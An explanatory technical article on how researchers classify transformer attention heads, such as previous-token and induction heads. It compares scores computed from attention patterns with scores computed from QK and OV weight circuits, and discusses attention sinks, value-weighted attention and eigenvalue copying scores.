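# Identifying Attention Head Types from Weights and from Attention Patterns

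## How an attention head decides where to look and what to write

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, that move information from one position in a text to another. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still study, has 144 heads, with 12 in each of its 12 layers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside trained networks, sort heads into named types. A *previous-token head* attends mostly to the position just before the current one. An *induction head* finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and makes the model more likely to predict that token.

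Two kinds of evidence can support such a name. A pattern signature is a score computed from where the head attends when the model runs on text. A weight signature is a score computed from the head's learned weights, without running the model. Patterns are easier to inspect. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) describes them as the half of attention that one can plot and read directly, and describes what a head moves as the opaque half, a dense vector whose coordinates need not correspond to anything a person could name. How safely one can infer a head's job from its pattern depends on how the two halves fit together, which takes a little linear algebra to explain.

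### From tokens to logits

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. An embedding matrix $W_E$ turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers. This vector starts the residual stream, a running vector kept at each token's position. Every head reads from the residual stream by multiplying it by a matrix and writes to it by adding a vector. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the residual stream into one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to one.

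Every component only adds to the stream, so the logits are a sum of separate contributions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives this sum term by term. A head's term, $W_U$ times its output, is its direct logit effect, the part of its effect on the next-token scores that doesn't pass through later layers.

The factorisation below comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. It leaves out bias terms, layer normalisation (a rescaling of the residual stream before each layer) and MLP layers (the blocks between attention layers that process each position on its own). The first two omissions matter little, because biases and, up to a variable scaling, normalisation can be folded into the weights. Omitting MLP layers is serious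 because they hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and the paper calls their absence a major weakness. The equations for a single head still hold in a model with MLP layers, since a head takes the residual stream as its input regardless of what produced it. The token-to-token versions further down hold less well in such a model.

### The two products inside a head

A head has four weight matrices. The query, key and value matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ each map a residual-stream vector of $d$ numbers to $d_h$ numbers, often 64 or 128, and the output matrix $W_O$ maps $d_h$ numbers back to $d$. We write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$.

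To find where position $i$ attends, the head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ and, for position $i$ and every earlier position $j$, a key $k_j = W_K x_j$. The attention score is their dot product, scaled:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K.$$

A softmax over $j$ turns the scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. The attention pattern is the table of these weights for one head and one text.

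To find what the head writes, it computes a value $v_j = W_V x_j$ at each position, averages the values with the weights $A_{ij}$, and multiplies the average by $W_O$. With the pattern given, all of this is linear, and the three steps collapse into one:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V.$$

For a whole text at once, Elhage and colleagues write $h(x) = (A \otimes W_{OV}) \cdot x$. The tensor product means that $A$ only mixes vectors across positions, while $W_{OV}$ transforms the vector at every position in the same way. $W_{QK}$ is the head's QK circuit and $W_{OV}$ is its OV circuit. Both are $d \times d$ matrices with rank at most $d_h$, so each head reads from and writes to a small subspace of the residual stream, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out for the OV circuit.

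Multiplying a head's QK and OV matrices by the embedding and unembedding matrices expresses them in terms of tokens. The full QK circuit, $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$, gives a score for each pair of current and attended tokens. The full OV circuit, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, gives, for each attended token, how much every logit would change if the head attended only to that token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each matrix has about 2.5 billion entries. In a one-layer attention-only model, these matrices and the direct path $W_U W_E$ account for all of the model's behaviour except its handling of position. In a deeper model, the residual stream also carries what earlier layers wrote, so the full circuits describe only the part of a head's behaviour that comes directly from the token embeddings.

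Because of the factorisation, the attending token can change how strongly a head writes information from the token it attends to, but not what that information is. Elhage and colleagues found heads that raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". In such a head, the QK circuit links "in" and "at" to the earlier "keep", and the OV circuit links "keep" to "mind" and "bay". Neither circuit links "in" specifically to "mind", so the same head must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

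In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained models small enough to show how both circuits work. Each text contained two names, one of which appeared twice, and the model had to predict the name that appeared once. A model with a single head failed. Its OV circuit raised each name's own logit, but its attention fell about equally on both names, and each ended up with a probability near one half. Adding a second head in the same layer raised accuracy to 100%. One head's output was then closest to the sum of the two names' directions, and the other's was closest to the correct name's direction minus the incorrect name's, so adding the two outputs roughly cancelled the incorrect name.

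### Why only the products matter

The four matrices contain more numbers than the head's behaviour depends on. For any invertible $d_h \times d_h$ matrix $M$, replacing $W_K$ with $M W_K$ and $W_Q$ with $M^{-\top} W_Q$ leaves every attention score unchanged, because the new product $W_Q^\top M^{-1} M W_K$ equals the old $W_{QK}$. Similarly, for any invertible $d_h \times d_h$ matrix $N$, replacing $W_V$ with $N W_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O N^{-1}$ leaves $W_{OV}$ unchanged.

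In the simplest case, doubling a head's query weights and halving its key weights doubles the size of $W_Q$ but doesn't change what the head computes. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) adds that the gradients of the two matrices scale in opposite directions, so a ranking of heads by gradient size may also change. A weight signature based on $W_Q$ or $W_V$ alone would measure an accident of how training split the product.

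The converse is a stronger result, a theorem that Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) restate in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*. If two attention layers compute the same function on all inputs, they must have the same number of heads and can differ only in the order of the heads and in invertible changes of the kind just described. The theorem assumes that every weight matrix has full rank and that no two heads in a layer share the same $W_{QK}$, which is true for almost all weights. The $(W_{QK}, W_{OV})$ pairs for all the heads are therefore enough to describe the layer, and can in principle be recovered from its behaviour.

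Many recent models use rotary position encodings, which rotate queries and keys, two coordinates at a time, by angles that depend on position. The score becomes $x_i^\top W_Q^\top R(i-j)\, W_K x_j$, where $R$ is a rotation set by the distance between the two positions, so the head has a different QK matrix for each distance. The matrix $M$ now cancels only if it commutes with $R$. Tran and colleagues show that the remaining freedom is one rotation and one scaling for each pair of coordinates, while the freedom on the OV side is unchanged. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) builds a weight signature on this family of matrices. Its caution about the signature applies more widely: weights show what a head can do, and a head that could respond strongly to position may still ignore it on a given text.

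### Freezing the pattern

Elhage and colleagues justify treating the two circuits separately with a thought experiment in which the model runs twice on the same text. The first run saves every head's attention pattern $A$, and the second uses the saved patterns instead of computing them from queries and keys. With every $A$ fixed, the logits of an attention-only model are a linear function of the input tokens.

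Suppose that on the second run someone also changes one head's $W_{OV}$. The head's output changes, but no head's pattern does. The head's own pattern would have stayed the same even without freezing, because the head computes it from the layer's input, before its own output reaches the stream. Freezing matters only for heads in later layers, which read a stream that includes the altered output and might otherwise attend elsewhere.

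Attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model's internal features lead to its output, rely on frozen attention patterns to keep the influences linear. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what this leaves out. Claude 3.5 Haiku read a text that mentioned Aunt Sally and later broke off after the word "Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". The original graph ran straight from the first "Sally" to the prediction. This was accurate but didn't explain why the heads had attended to that word rather than another, because freezing the patterns had left the QK circuits out of the graph.

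### Why a pattern does not fix a write

The case against reading a head's function off its pattern needs three premises.

1. For a given input to the layer, a head's query and key weights, together with any position encoding, determine its attention pattern.
2. For a given input and a given pattern, the value and output weights determine what the head writes.
3. The query and key weights are separate parameters from the value and output weights, and nothing in the architecture ties one pair to the other.

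Any attention pattern a head can produce is therefore compatible with any OV circuit of rank up to $d_h$, so even knowing a head's pattern on every possible text does not determine what it writes.

Two heads with identical attention patterns can have opposite effects on the output, as a toy case shows. Let the vocabulary be three tokens, A, B and C, whose embeddings are unit vectors at right angles, and let the unembedding take the component along each direction as that token's logit. Two heads have the same QK circuit, and at the current position both give an attention weight of 1 to an earlier B. The first has $W_{OV} = 2I$ and the second has $W_{OV} = -2I$. (A real head could do this only within a subspace of $d_h$ dimensions; here $d_h = d = 3$.) The first head writes $+2$ times B's embedding, which raises B's logit by 2, and the second writes $-2$ times it, which lowers the logit by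 2. If the rest of the model leaves the three logits equal, the first head takes B's probability from 33% to 79%, and the second takes it to 6%. No score computed from the patterns alone can separate the heads. Weighting each attention entry by the length of the vector written would not help, since both vectors have length 2. The eigenvalue copying score, which summarizes the signs of a matrix's eigenvalues, does separate them when applied to the OV circuits, giving $+1$ for the first head and $-1$ for the second.

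Training does produce heads with this kind of OV circuit. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) examines a small model that learned to continue sequences in which each term is a fixed linear function of the previous term plus a constant. Some of its second-layer heads have a QK circuit close to a positive identity matrix and an OV circuit close to a negative identity matrix. They attend to vectors similar to the current one and write the negatives of those vectors, but a head that copies the vectors could have the same attention patterns.

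Training adjusts a head's four weight matrices together to reduce one loss. The update to the OV circuit depends on which tokens the head attends to, and the update to the QK circuit depends on what the head would write if it attended elsewhere. Certain attention patterns might therefore occur with certain writes so regularly that the pattern is a good guide to what the head writes. Premise 3 doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only whether the architecture permits heads with the same pattern to write different things, not how often training produces such heads.

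*Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, provides some evidence for such a coupling. The group trained a replacement for the attention layers of an 18-layer model, using 100,000 features that each learn jointly what information to move and which heads' patterns to move it with. They compared it with versions whose features were learned without information about the movement. In one comparison the joint features looked somewhat cleaner, which the group considers weak evidence. In a second, the uncoupled features were substantially harder to interpret, and over most of the range the uncoupled model reconstructed attention outputs comparably or worse. The group concludes that where a head looks and what it moves are probably coupled, but asks readers to treat the work like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

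That finding is too weak to justify labeling heads by their attention patterns. It concerns features, which in this work are usually spread over several heads, and a statistical association between where features attend and what they write doesn't mean that the same pattern always comes with the same write. The same study found clusters of features that share an attention pattern but carry different information. So the logic shows only that patterns can mislead, and we need measurements on trained heads to learn how often they do.

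### What a head label claims

Calling a head an "induction head" can imply three different claims: where the head looks, what it writes about what it finds there, and how later computation uses that output. Attention patterns give direct evidence about the first. Testing the second requires examining the OV circuit or measuring the head's output. The third depends on other components, so studying the head alone cannot establish it.

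"Previous-token head", taken literally, claims only the first. Yet the interest of these heads lies mostly in the third, because of what they do for induction heads. Consider a text of the form A B … A, where the model has just read the second A. Earlier, at B's position, a previous-token head attended to the first A and wrote $W_{OV}^{(1)} x_A$ into the stream. When a later head computes its key at B's position, that key includes the written material, and the score between the second A and B gains the term

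$$x_A^\top\, W_{QK}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)}\, x_A.$$

If the product of the two matrices pairs each token with itself, the term is large wherever the preceding token matches the current one, and the later head attends to B. This is K-composition, in which an earlier head's output enters a later head's keys and changes where that head attends. A composition score, computed from the two heads' weights, estimates how strongly they could connect in this way. A different head that attends to the previous token just as consistently would get the same label, but it would contribute nothing to this induction head if it wrote into directions that $W_{QK}^{(2)}$ does not read.

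The literature defines induction heads in two ways, by mechanism and by behaviour. Elhage and colleagues described the mechanism in two-layer models, including the previous-token head and K-composition. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, needed a definition they could apply to large models, so they defined the type by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output must raise the attended token's logit. This definition covers where the head attends and what it writes, but not the mechanism. Heads also meet it to different degrees. Olsson and colleagues found a continuum of scores, with a clear group of heads far above chance.

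The forum post *Some common confusion about induction heads* shows that the behavioural definition can give the same label to heads whose outputs have different uses. Four heads in GPT-2 small, all labelled induction heads from their behaviour on random tokens, rank in the top tenth both for attending in the induction manner and for copying. All four also take part when the model completes a sentence like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Two of them, in layer 9, copy the right name towards the output. The other two, in layers 5 and 6, feed intermediate heads that influence what the layer 9 heads do.

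Researchers usually test the third claim by ablation, removing or replacing a head's output to see what changes. The result depends on whether later heads are allowed to recompute their attention patterns afterwards. Elhage and colleagues used saved patterns in their ablations to isolate effects that pass through values from those that pass through queries and keys. With saved patterns, a previous-token head would seem not to help an induction head find its target, because the induction head would still attend to the right token after the ablation. If later heads recompute their patterns, the ablation also reveals the effect of removing the previous-token head's contribution to the induction head's keys.

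## What scores based on attention patterns measure

Researchers measure where a head attends by averaging the weights in selected cells of its attention pattern, with different cells for each head type. Which heads receive a label also depends on the text the model reads and the score threshold, and papers that use the same name for a score sometimes use different texts or thresholds.

### Three scores on one short sequence

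Take the sequence A B C A B C with a start token S in front, a special marker that many models see at the beginning of every text. Each row of the table below is a current token, and each column is a position it might attend to. A dot marks a cell that none of the three scores uses. (S can attend only to itself, so the table leaves out its row.)

| Current token | S0 | A1 | B2 | C3 | A4 | B5 | C6 |
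|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | P | · | | | | | |
| B2 | · | P | · | | | | |
| C3 | · | · | P | · | | | |
| A4 | · | D | M | P | · | | |
| B5 | · | · | D | M | P | · | |
| C6 | · | · | · | D | M | P | · |

The previous-token score is the average of the P cells, $A_{i,i-1}$. Olsson and colleagues compute it on text from the training distribution. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which traced how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about John and Mary, computes it on random tokens. Head 11 in layer 4 and head 2 in layer 2 score highest there. The duplicate-token score averages the D cells, which link a token to its own earlier occurrence. The prefix-matching score averages the M cells, which link a token to the token that followed that occurrence.

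For prefix matching, Olsson and colleagues draw 25 random tokens, leaving out the most common and the least common ones. They repeat the block four times, put a start token in front, run the model, and average the result over ten such sequences. Let $R$ be the positions in the second, third and fourth blocks, and let $T(i)$ be the positions that directly follow earlier occurrences of token $i$. The score is then

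$$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R}\;\sum_{j \in T(i)} A_{ij}.$$

A head that spread its attention evenly over all available positions would score about 0.03, and a perfect prefix-matching head would score 1.

Because the tokens are random, nothing in training makes B a likely successor of A, so a head can't score well by attending to tokens that merely look plausible. The block also has to be long enough. In A B A B, the token after the earlier A is also the token just before the current one, so a previous-token head would get a perfect prefix-matching score. A block of 25 tokens separates these two positions, but it doesn't exclude a head that always attends exactly 24 positions back, whatever the tokens are. Detecting such a head would require varying the block length.

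The inner sum in the formula is an interpretation, because the published description mentions only averaging all the relevant entries. With four blocks, the rows that contain targets have two target cells each on average, and the weights in each row sum to 1, so a plain average over cells could never exceed 0.5. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) repeats 50 random tokens four times and reports scores of up to 0.98 in Meta's Llama-3-8B. Its calculation must therefore add up the targets in each row or count only one of them. Adding them up hides how a head divides its attention among the repeats, which can differ between heads. Saanum (2025) found some heads that use the tokens before each earlier occurrence to choose which successor to attend to.

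### How the recipe changes the label

The choice between the D cells and the M cells matters most. Olsson and colleagues corrected their definition in September 2022, and the new wording, taken literally, points to the token *before* the earlier occurrence. But the same passage says the head attends to the token that induction would suggest comes next, so they clearly mean the M cells. Others have read it differently. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) cites them for a "prefix matching score" that measures attention from the second A to the first, and *Some common confusion about induction heads* describes the score the same way. Under that reading, a perfect induction head scores 0 and a perfect duplicate-token head scores 1. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also measures the D cells, under the name "induction score", though it also reports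 the other convention.

When a word spans several tokens, a score can also measure attention to the word's last token. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) scores this separately from attention to the next token. Heads that copy whole concepts tend to score high on last-token attention, although each model also has a few heads that seem to copy both individual tokens and whole concepts.

The source of the random tokens matters less, but it can still change a score. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) draws 50 tokens uniformly from the whole vocabulary, repeats them once, and counts only attention to the token right after the current token's match one block back. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a uniform draw rarely picks the same token twice within a block. If tokens came up as often as they do in ordinary text, one that makes up 5% of the text would appear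 two or three times in a block of 50. A head could then attend to a token that followed a different occurrence of the current token and get no credit for it. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026), which studies arithmetic in small models, draws only from digits, operators and common mathematical tokens. If that pool held 100 tokens, a block of 50 would contain about 12 accidental pairs, but the test would use the kind of token that appears in the task.

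*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) computes the induction score for Claude 3.5 Haiku on ordinary text instead of random tokens. This finds heads that copy literally, most of them in early layers, but does not measure the fuzzier matching of later heads. One later head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" had not appeared before, so none of the head's attention from that word counted towards the score, but the head was matching on the vowel sound and then copying the line break as a literal induction head would.

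The start token matters because heads attend to it by default. The forum post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* notes that induction heads often attend to the first token when the current one has not occurred earlier. Olsson and colleagues warn that without a start token, some heads that do match prefixes on real text get anomalously low scores on the random sequences.

Software settings can have a similar effect. The `head_detector` module in TransformerLens, a widely used open-source library, by default divides the attention on the target cells by all the attention in the pattern. Suppose a perfect induction head processes the text S A B C A B C, where S is the start token, and attends to S whenever it has nothing to match. Its target cells hold 3 of the 7 units of attention, so it scores 0.43. The same head scores 1 on the same text when the option to exclude attention to the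 start token is on.

The number of heads identified also depends on the threshold. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism*, about 3% of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads, or around 30, score 0.3 or higher. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a close relative with the same number of heads, and requires a head to be in the top 5% for both prefix matching and a measured copying score. Only 7 heads qualify. The top 5% on either score is about 51 heads, so about 44 of the top prefix-matching heads miss the cut-off for copying. A percentile cut-off on a single score selects the same share of heads from every model, including an untrained one. Taking the top $k$ heads, as *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* does, selects the same number from every model, however low their scores are.

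### Attention weight is not the amount moved

All these scores add up attention weights. Position $j$ contributes the vector $A_{ij} W_{OV} x_j$ to the head's output at position $i$. The length of this vector is $A_{ij}\,\lVert W_{OV} x_j\rVert$, so a position with a large attention weight can still contribute little if $W_{OV} x_j$ is short.

Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to the start token and 0.1 to the previous token, and that $W_{OV}x_j$ is a tenth as long for the start token as for the previous token. The lengths of their contributions are then in the ratio 0.09 to 0.10. Dividing each length by the total for its row gives a value-weighted pattern, in which the previous token's share rises from 10% to 53%. This head would rank low on the plain previous-token score but would be among the plausible candidates on the value-weighted score.

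In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues proposed measuring these lengths, a method they called norm-based analysis. They applied it to BERT, a Google model that reads text in both directions, using 992 Wikipedia passages. Earlier researchers had found that BERT's heads put a lot of attention on punctuation and on [SEP], a token that separates passages. Kobayashi and colleagues confirmed the large weights but found that these tokens contributed little to the output. For [SEP], weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two factors tended to cancel. The correlation for ordinary tokens was only −0.06.

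They also found that common words had shorter vectors. A word's frequency rank, where 1 is the most common, correlated at 0.75 with vector length but hardly at all with attention weight (0.06). If other models behave the same way, a test on random tokens, most of them rare, involves longer vectors than the head usually handles.

Many later studies report the length of the value vector $W_V x_j$ instead of the length of $W_{OV}x_j$. Using $W_{OV}x_j$ is safer, because switching between the interchangeable versions of $W_V$ described in the previous section can change which of two value vectors is longer but leaves $W_{OV}x_j$ the same.

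A value-weighted score is a hybrid because it uses the value and output weights as well as the attention pattern. However, it measures only the length of the vectors those weights produce, so it cannot distinguish the two toy heads from the previous section.

### Resting on the first token

Softmax forces each row of attention to sum to 1, so a head must attend somewhere even when no token is relevant to it. In most models it then attends to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) count a head as having a sink if the first token receives more than 0.3 of its attention on average over 64-token texts. By that measure, 99% of the heads in Llama-3-8B have one on natural text, and 91% on random tokens. When they trained models of up to a billion parameters with unnormalised sigmoid attention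 instead of softmax, sinks did not appear.

A head can rest on a position regardless of which token is there. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) measured the attention from later tokens to the first position, which averaged 56% in layers 4 to 11. Blanking out the first token's embedding left this figure unchanged, but replacing the first position's encoding with the second's cut it to under 2%. A GPT-2 head therefore rests on whichever token comes first. If a researcher leaves out the start token, the head rests on the first random token, and some of that attention lands in a D cell.

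A head attending to a sink token writes little if that token's value vector is short. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes a head in Google's Gemma 7B that becomes active when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token. In the example plotted, the start token had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest. This head's previous-token score would be tiny when averaged over ordinary text, even though the head attends to the previous token when it writes something. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) proposes that many heads in trained models switch between active and dormant phases like this.

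*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) finds that the strongest induction head in Gemma-2-2B, with an induction score of 0.94, is nearly inactive on generic text, where it ranks 203rd of the 208 heads surveyed. The repeated random tokens used to measure induction bring out a behaviour that the head seldom shows, so they are a sensitive test of what a head can do but a poor way to estimate how often it does it.

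A head that puts all its attention on the sink can still produce output, however. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) proves that this output is zero only if the sink's value vector is exactly zero. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues measured five models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026). The sink's value vector was typically between 0.05 and 0.30 times as long as an ordinary one, and tended to point slightly away from the others. At the upper end of that range, an attention weight of 0.9 on the sink contributes 0.27, against 0.10 from everything else, so the sink supplies most of the output. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) argues that in multimodal models this contribution acts as a shared bias added to every token's output. Value weighting handles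 such cases better than deleting the first column, because it discounts the sink only to the extent that its value vector is short.

### Replacing patterns with programs

A pattern score measures how closely a head's attention resembles an ideal pattern. A stricter test is to substitute the ideal pattern into the model and measure how much of the head's effect on the loss remains. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research did this in small two-layer models, in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the difference in loss between ablating a previous-token head and leaving it intact. For an induction head, attention to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%, and allowing matches of two tokens in a row added another 10%. In these models, the label "induction head" therefore leaves out more of the head's attention pattern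 than "previous-token head" does.

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, extended the idea to every head in larger models. They recorded each head's patterns on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and gave a summary to Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote a Python function that takes a sentence and returns a full table of attention weights. They scored each function by its overlap with the real pattern: the sum over cells of the smaller of the two weights, divided by the sum of the larger. Each head could then use the best program written for any head in its model. Fewer than 1,000 programs covered GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B, with a median overlap of up to 70%. (The paper's averages are not fully consistent. For GPT-2 the main text gives 69% and the appendix 61%.)

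They then replaced heads with programs, starting with the heads the programs matched best. Replacing 25% of the heads across the three models raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by as little as 16% on average. Accuracy on six question-answering benchmarks held up until they had replaced 30–40% of the heads.

Replacing a head with a program replaces only the QK circuit's computation and leaves the OV circuit unchanged. The paper doesn't discuss what happens to the value and output weights, but this follows from its definitions. The intervention substitutes the program's table for the matrix $A$, and the program returns only that table. The model still needs $W_{OV}x_j$ at every position to compute the head's output, and only the original weights can supply it.

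The experiment is good evidence that many heads attend according to rules that can be computed from the text alone, but it doesn't directly test what those heads write. A single program can be the best match for several heads, and each head still writes through its own OV circuit. Hayes and colleagues conclude that their method almost completely captures the functional role of up to 30–40% of heads, but this is true, at most, of the heads' attention patterns. A comparable test of what heads write would have to replace the OV circuits too, or swap them between heads with the same program.

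Resting heads inflate the result even when it is taken only as a measure of attention patterns. First-token programs are the best match for a substantial fraction of GPT-2's heads, and the overlap measure gives these heads overly high scores. Suppose two heads each put 0.9 of their attention on the start token, but one puts the remaining 0.1 on the previous token and the other puts it on the M cell. Their overlap is 0.9 / 1.1, or 82%, although one is a weak previous-token head and the other a weak induction head.

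Hayes and colleagues' own controls support this. In TinyLlama, replacing up to about a quarter of the heads with programs did no better than setting their outputs to zero. Hayes and colleagues attribute this to the best-matched heads being mostly sinks, which can be removed with little effect on the model. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, the programs raised perplexity less than zeroing did at every replacement level tested, so the patterns do contribute to performance in those models.

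Another control gives indirect evidence about what heads write. When Hayes and colleagues gave heads programs from the wrong category, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads, far more than when they deleted the heads. The likely reason is that the OV circuits were still working, so a head that should have attended to a token with a short value vector instead wrote long vectors about tokens it would normally ignore.

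### The case for pattern scores

Pattern scores take little compute. One pass over about a hundred tokens is enough to score every head in a model, and researchers don't have to decide beforehand which heads to examine or how they connect. *Induction Mosaic* used a single test on repeated random tokens to chart the induction scores of every head in about 40 open models.

The same method also works on models with quite different internals, since nearly all of them produce a table of attention weights. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examines a model with multi-head latent attention, which computes keys and values from one compressed vector. A weight signature would have to account for the compression, but the previous-token and induction scores needed no change. By these scores, the model has previous-token heads in layers 1 to 5 and five induction heads, all in layer 12. *LLM Circuit Analyses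 Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) uses behavioural scores to track several head types across the saved training checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models. In most model sizes, induction heads appeared soon after two billion tokens of training. Checking that by hand from the weights would mean redoing the analysis for every checkpoint.

The best argument for pattern scores is that they include everything that affects where a head attends. The attention weights $A_{ij}$ come from the actual residual stream, so they reflect what earlier heads and MLP layers wrote, as well as the biases, normalisation and position encodings that simpler weight-based formulas omit. Luger and colleagues give an example from a text about a trip to Zambia, in which one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word "a" with a weight of 0.87. An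 earlier head had written information about Zambia at the position of "a". When they changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. A full QK circuit computed from the embeddings of "Ivory" and "a" would have missed this, because the word "a" itself has nothing to do with Zambia.

Pattern scores may not be comparable between architectures, because the share of attention that heads place on the first token can differ. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Qiu and colleagues added a gate that lets each head scale down its own output. The share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. Each row of attention weights still sums to 1, so about 42 percentage points moved to other positions, where they can raise pattern scores even if the gate then suppresses most of what the head writes.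 A threshold chosen on an ungated model would therefore not mean the same thing on a gated one.

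## How the output-value weights show whether a head copies

A head copies if it raises the logit of the token it attends to. Its full OV circuit, $M = W_U W_{OV} W_E$, shows whether it does. Each column of $M$ corresponds to an attended token and each row to an output logit, so the diagonal entry $M_{jj}$ is the effect of attending to token $j$ on that token's own logit.

It is easy to check whether a head copies a particular token, because this only requires looking at one column. To label the whole head, researchers have to summarise about 50,000 columns, and they have used several methods that can give different results.

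### What a positive eigenvalue means

An eigenvector of $M$ is a vector $v$ that $M$ only rescales, so that $Mv = \lambda v$, where the number $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. The rows and columns of $M$ list the same tokens in the same order, so $v$ describes both a weighted mix of input tokens and a weighted mix of output logits. Attending to the mix raises the logits of the same tokens in the same proportions if $\lambda$ is positive, and lowers them if $\lambda$ is negative.

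Most eigenvectors have both positive and negative entries. Elhage and colleagues suggest reading such a vector as two opposed sets of tokens, such as singular and plural words, where attending to a token in one set raises the logits of that set and lowers those of the other. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "cat" and "cats", and attending to either word raises its own logit by 1 and lowers the other's by 1. Then "cat minus cats" is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2, and "cat plus cats" is one with eigenvalue 0 because the two effects cancel.

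Eigenvalues can also be complex numbers. For a matrix of real numbers they come in pairs $a \pm bi$, and each pair means that $M$ rotates some mixes of tokens into others as well as rescaling them. The eigenvalue copying score combines all the eigenvalues into one number:

$$c(M) = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}.$$

The imaginary parts cancel in the numerator but still add to the absolute values in the denominator, so rotation moves the score towards zero. A matrix whose only eigenvalues are $1 \pm i$ has a score of $2/2.83$, or 0.71. The score is 1 only if every non-zero eigenvalue is a positive real number, and −1 only if every one is a negative real number.

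Adhikari calls this quantity the fraction of positive eigenvalues, which is misleading because it can be negative and because large eigenvalues count for more. One eigenvalue of 10 and nine of −1 give a score of $1/19$, or about 0.05, although nine in ten are negative. A score near zero can also come from a head that clearly copies along some directions and partly inverts along others. In Adhikari's two-head model, one head's OV circuit amplifies what it reads without rotating or inverting it, but the other head shows this mixed behavior. Half of its eigenvalues are real and positive, and the other half are complex with negative real parts.

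The score also does not depend on the size of a head's output. Doubling $W_O$ doubles every eigenvalue and leaves the ratio unchanged, so a head that barely affects the logits can score 1.

### Shrinking the matrix

Computing the eigenvalues of a 50,000 × 50,000 matrix directly would be very slow. Elhage and colleagues avoid this with a standard identity: for any two matrices $A$ and $B$ whose products in both orders exist, $AB$ and $BA$ have the same non-zero eigenvalues. The proof takes one line. If $ABv = \lambda v$ and $\lambda$ is not zero, then $BA(Bv) = B(ABv) = \lambda (Bv)$, so $Bv$ is an eigenvector of $BA$ with the same eigenvalue. ($Bv$ can't be zero, because $ABv$ would then be zero too.)

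To use the identity, split $M$ at its narrowest point:

$$M = \underbrace{(W_U W_O)}_{A}\,\underbrace{(W_V W_E)}_{B}, \qquad BA = W_V\,(W_E W_U)\,W_O.$$

$A$ has 50,000 rows and $d_h$ columns, and $B$ has the reverse shape, so $BA$ is only $d_h \times d_h$. With $d_h = 64$, $BA$ has 4,096 entries, while $M$ has 2.5 billion. The remaining eigenvalues of $M$ are all zero, so they add nothing to either sum in the score. The product $W_E W_U$ is the same for every head, so one needs to compute it only once per model.

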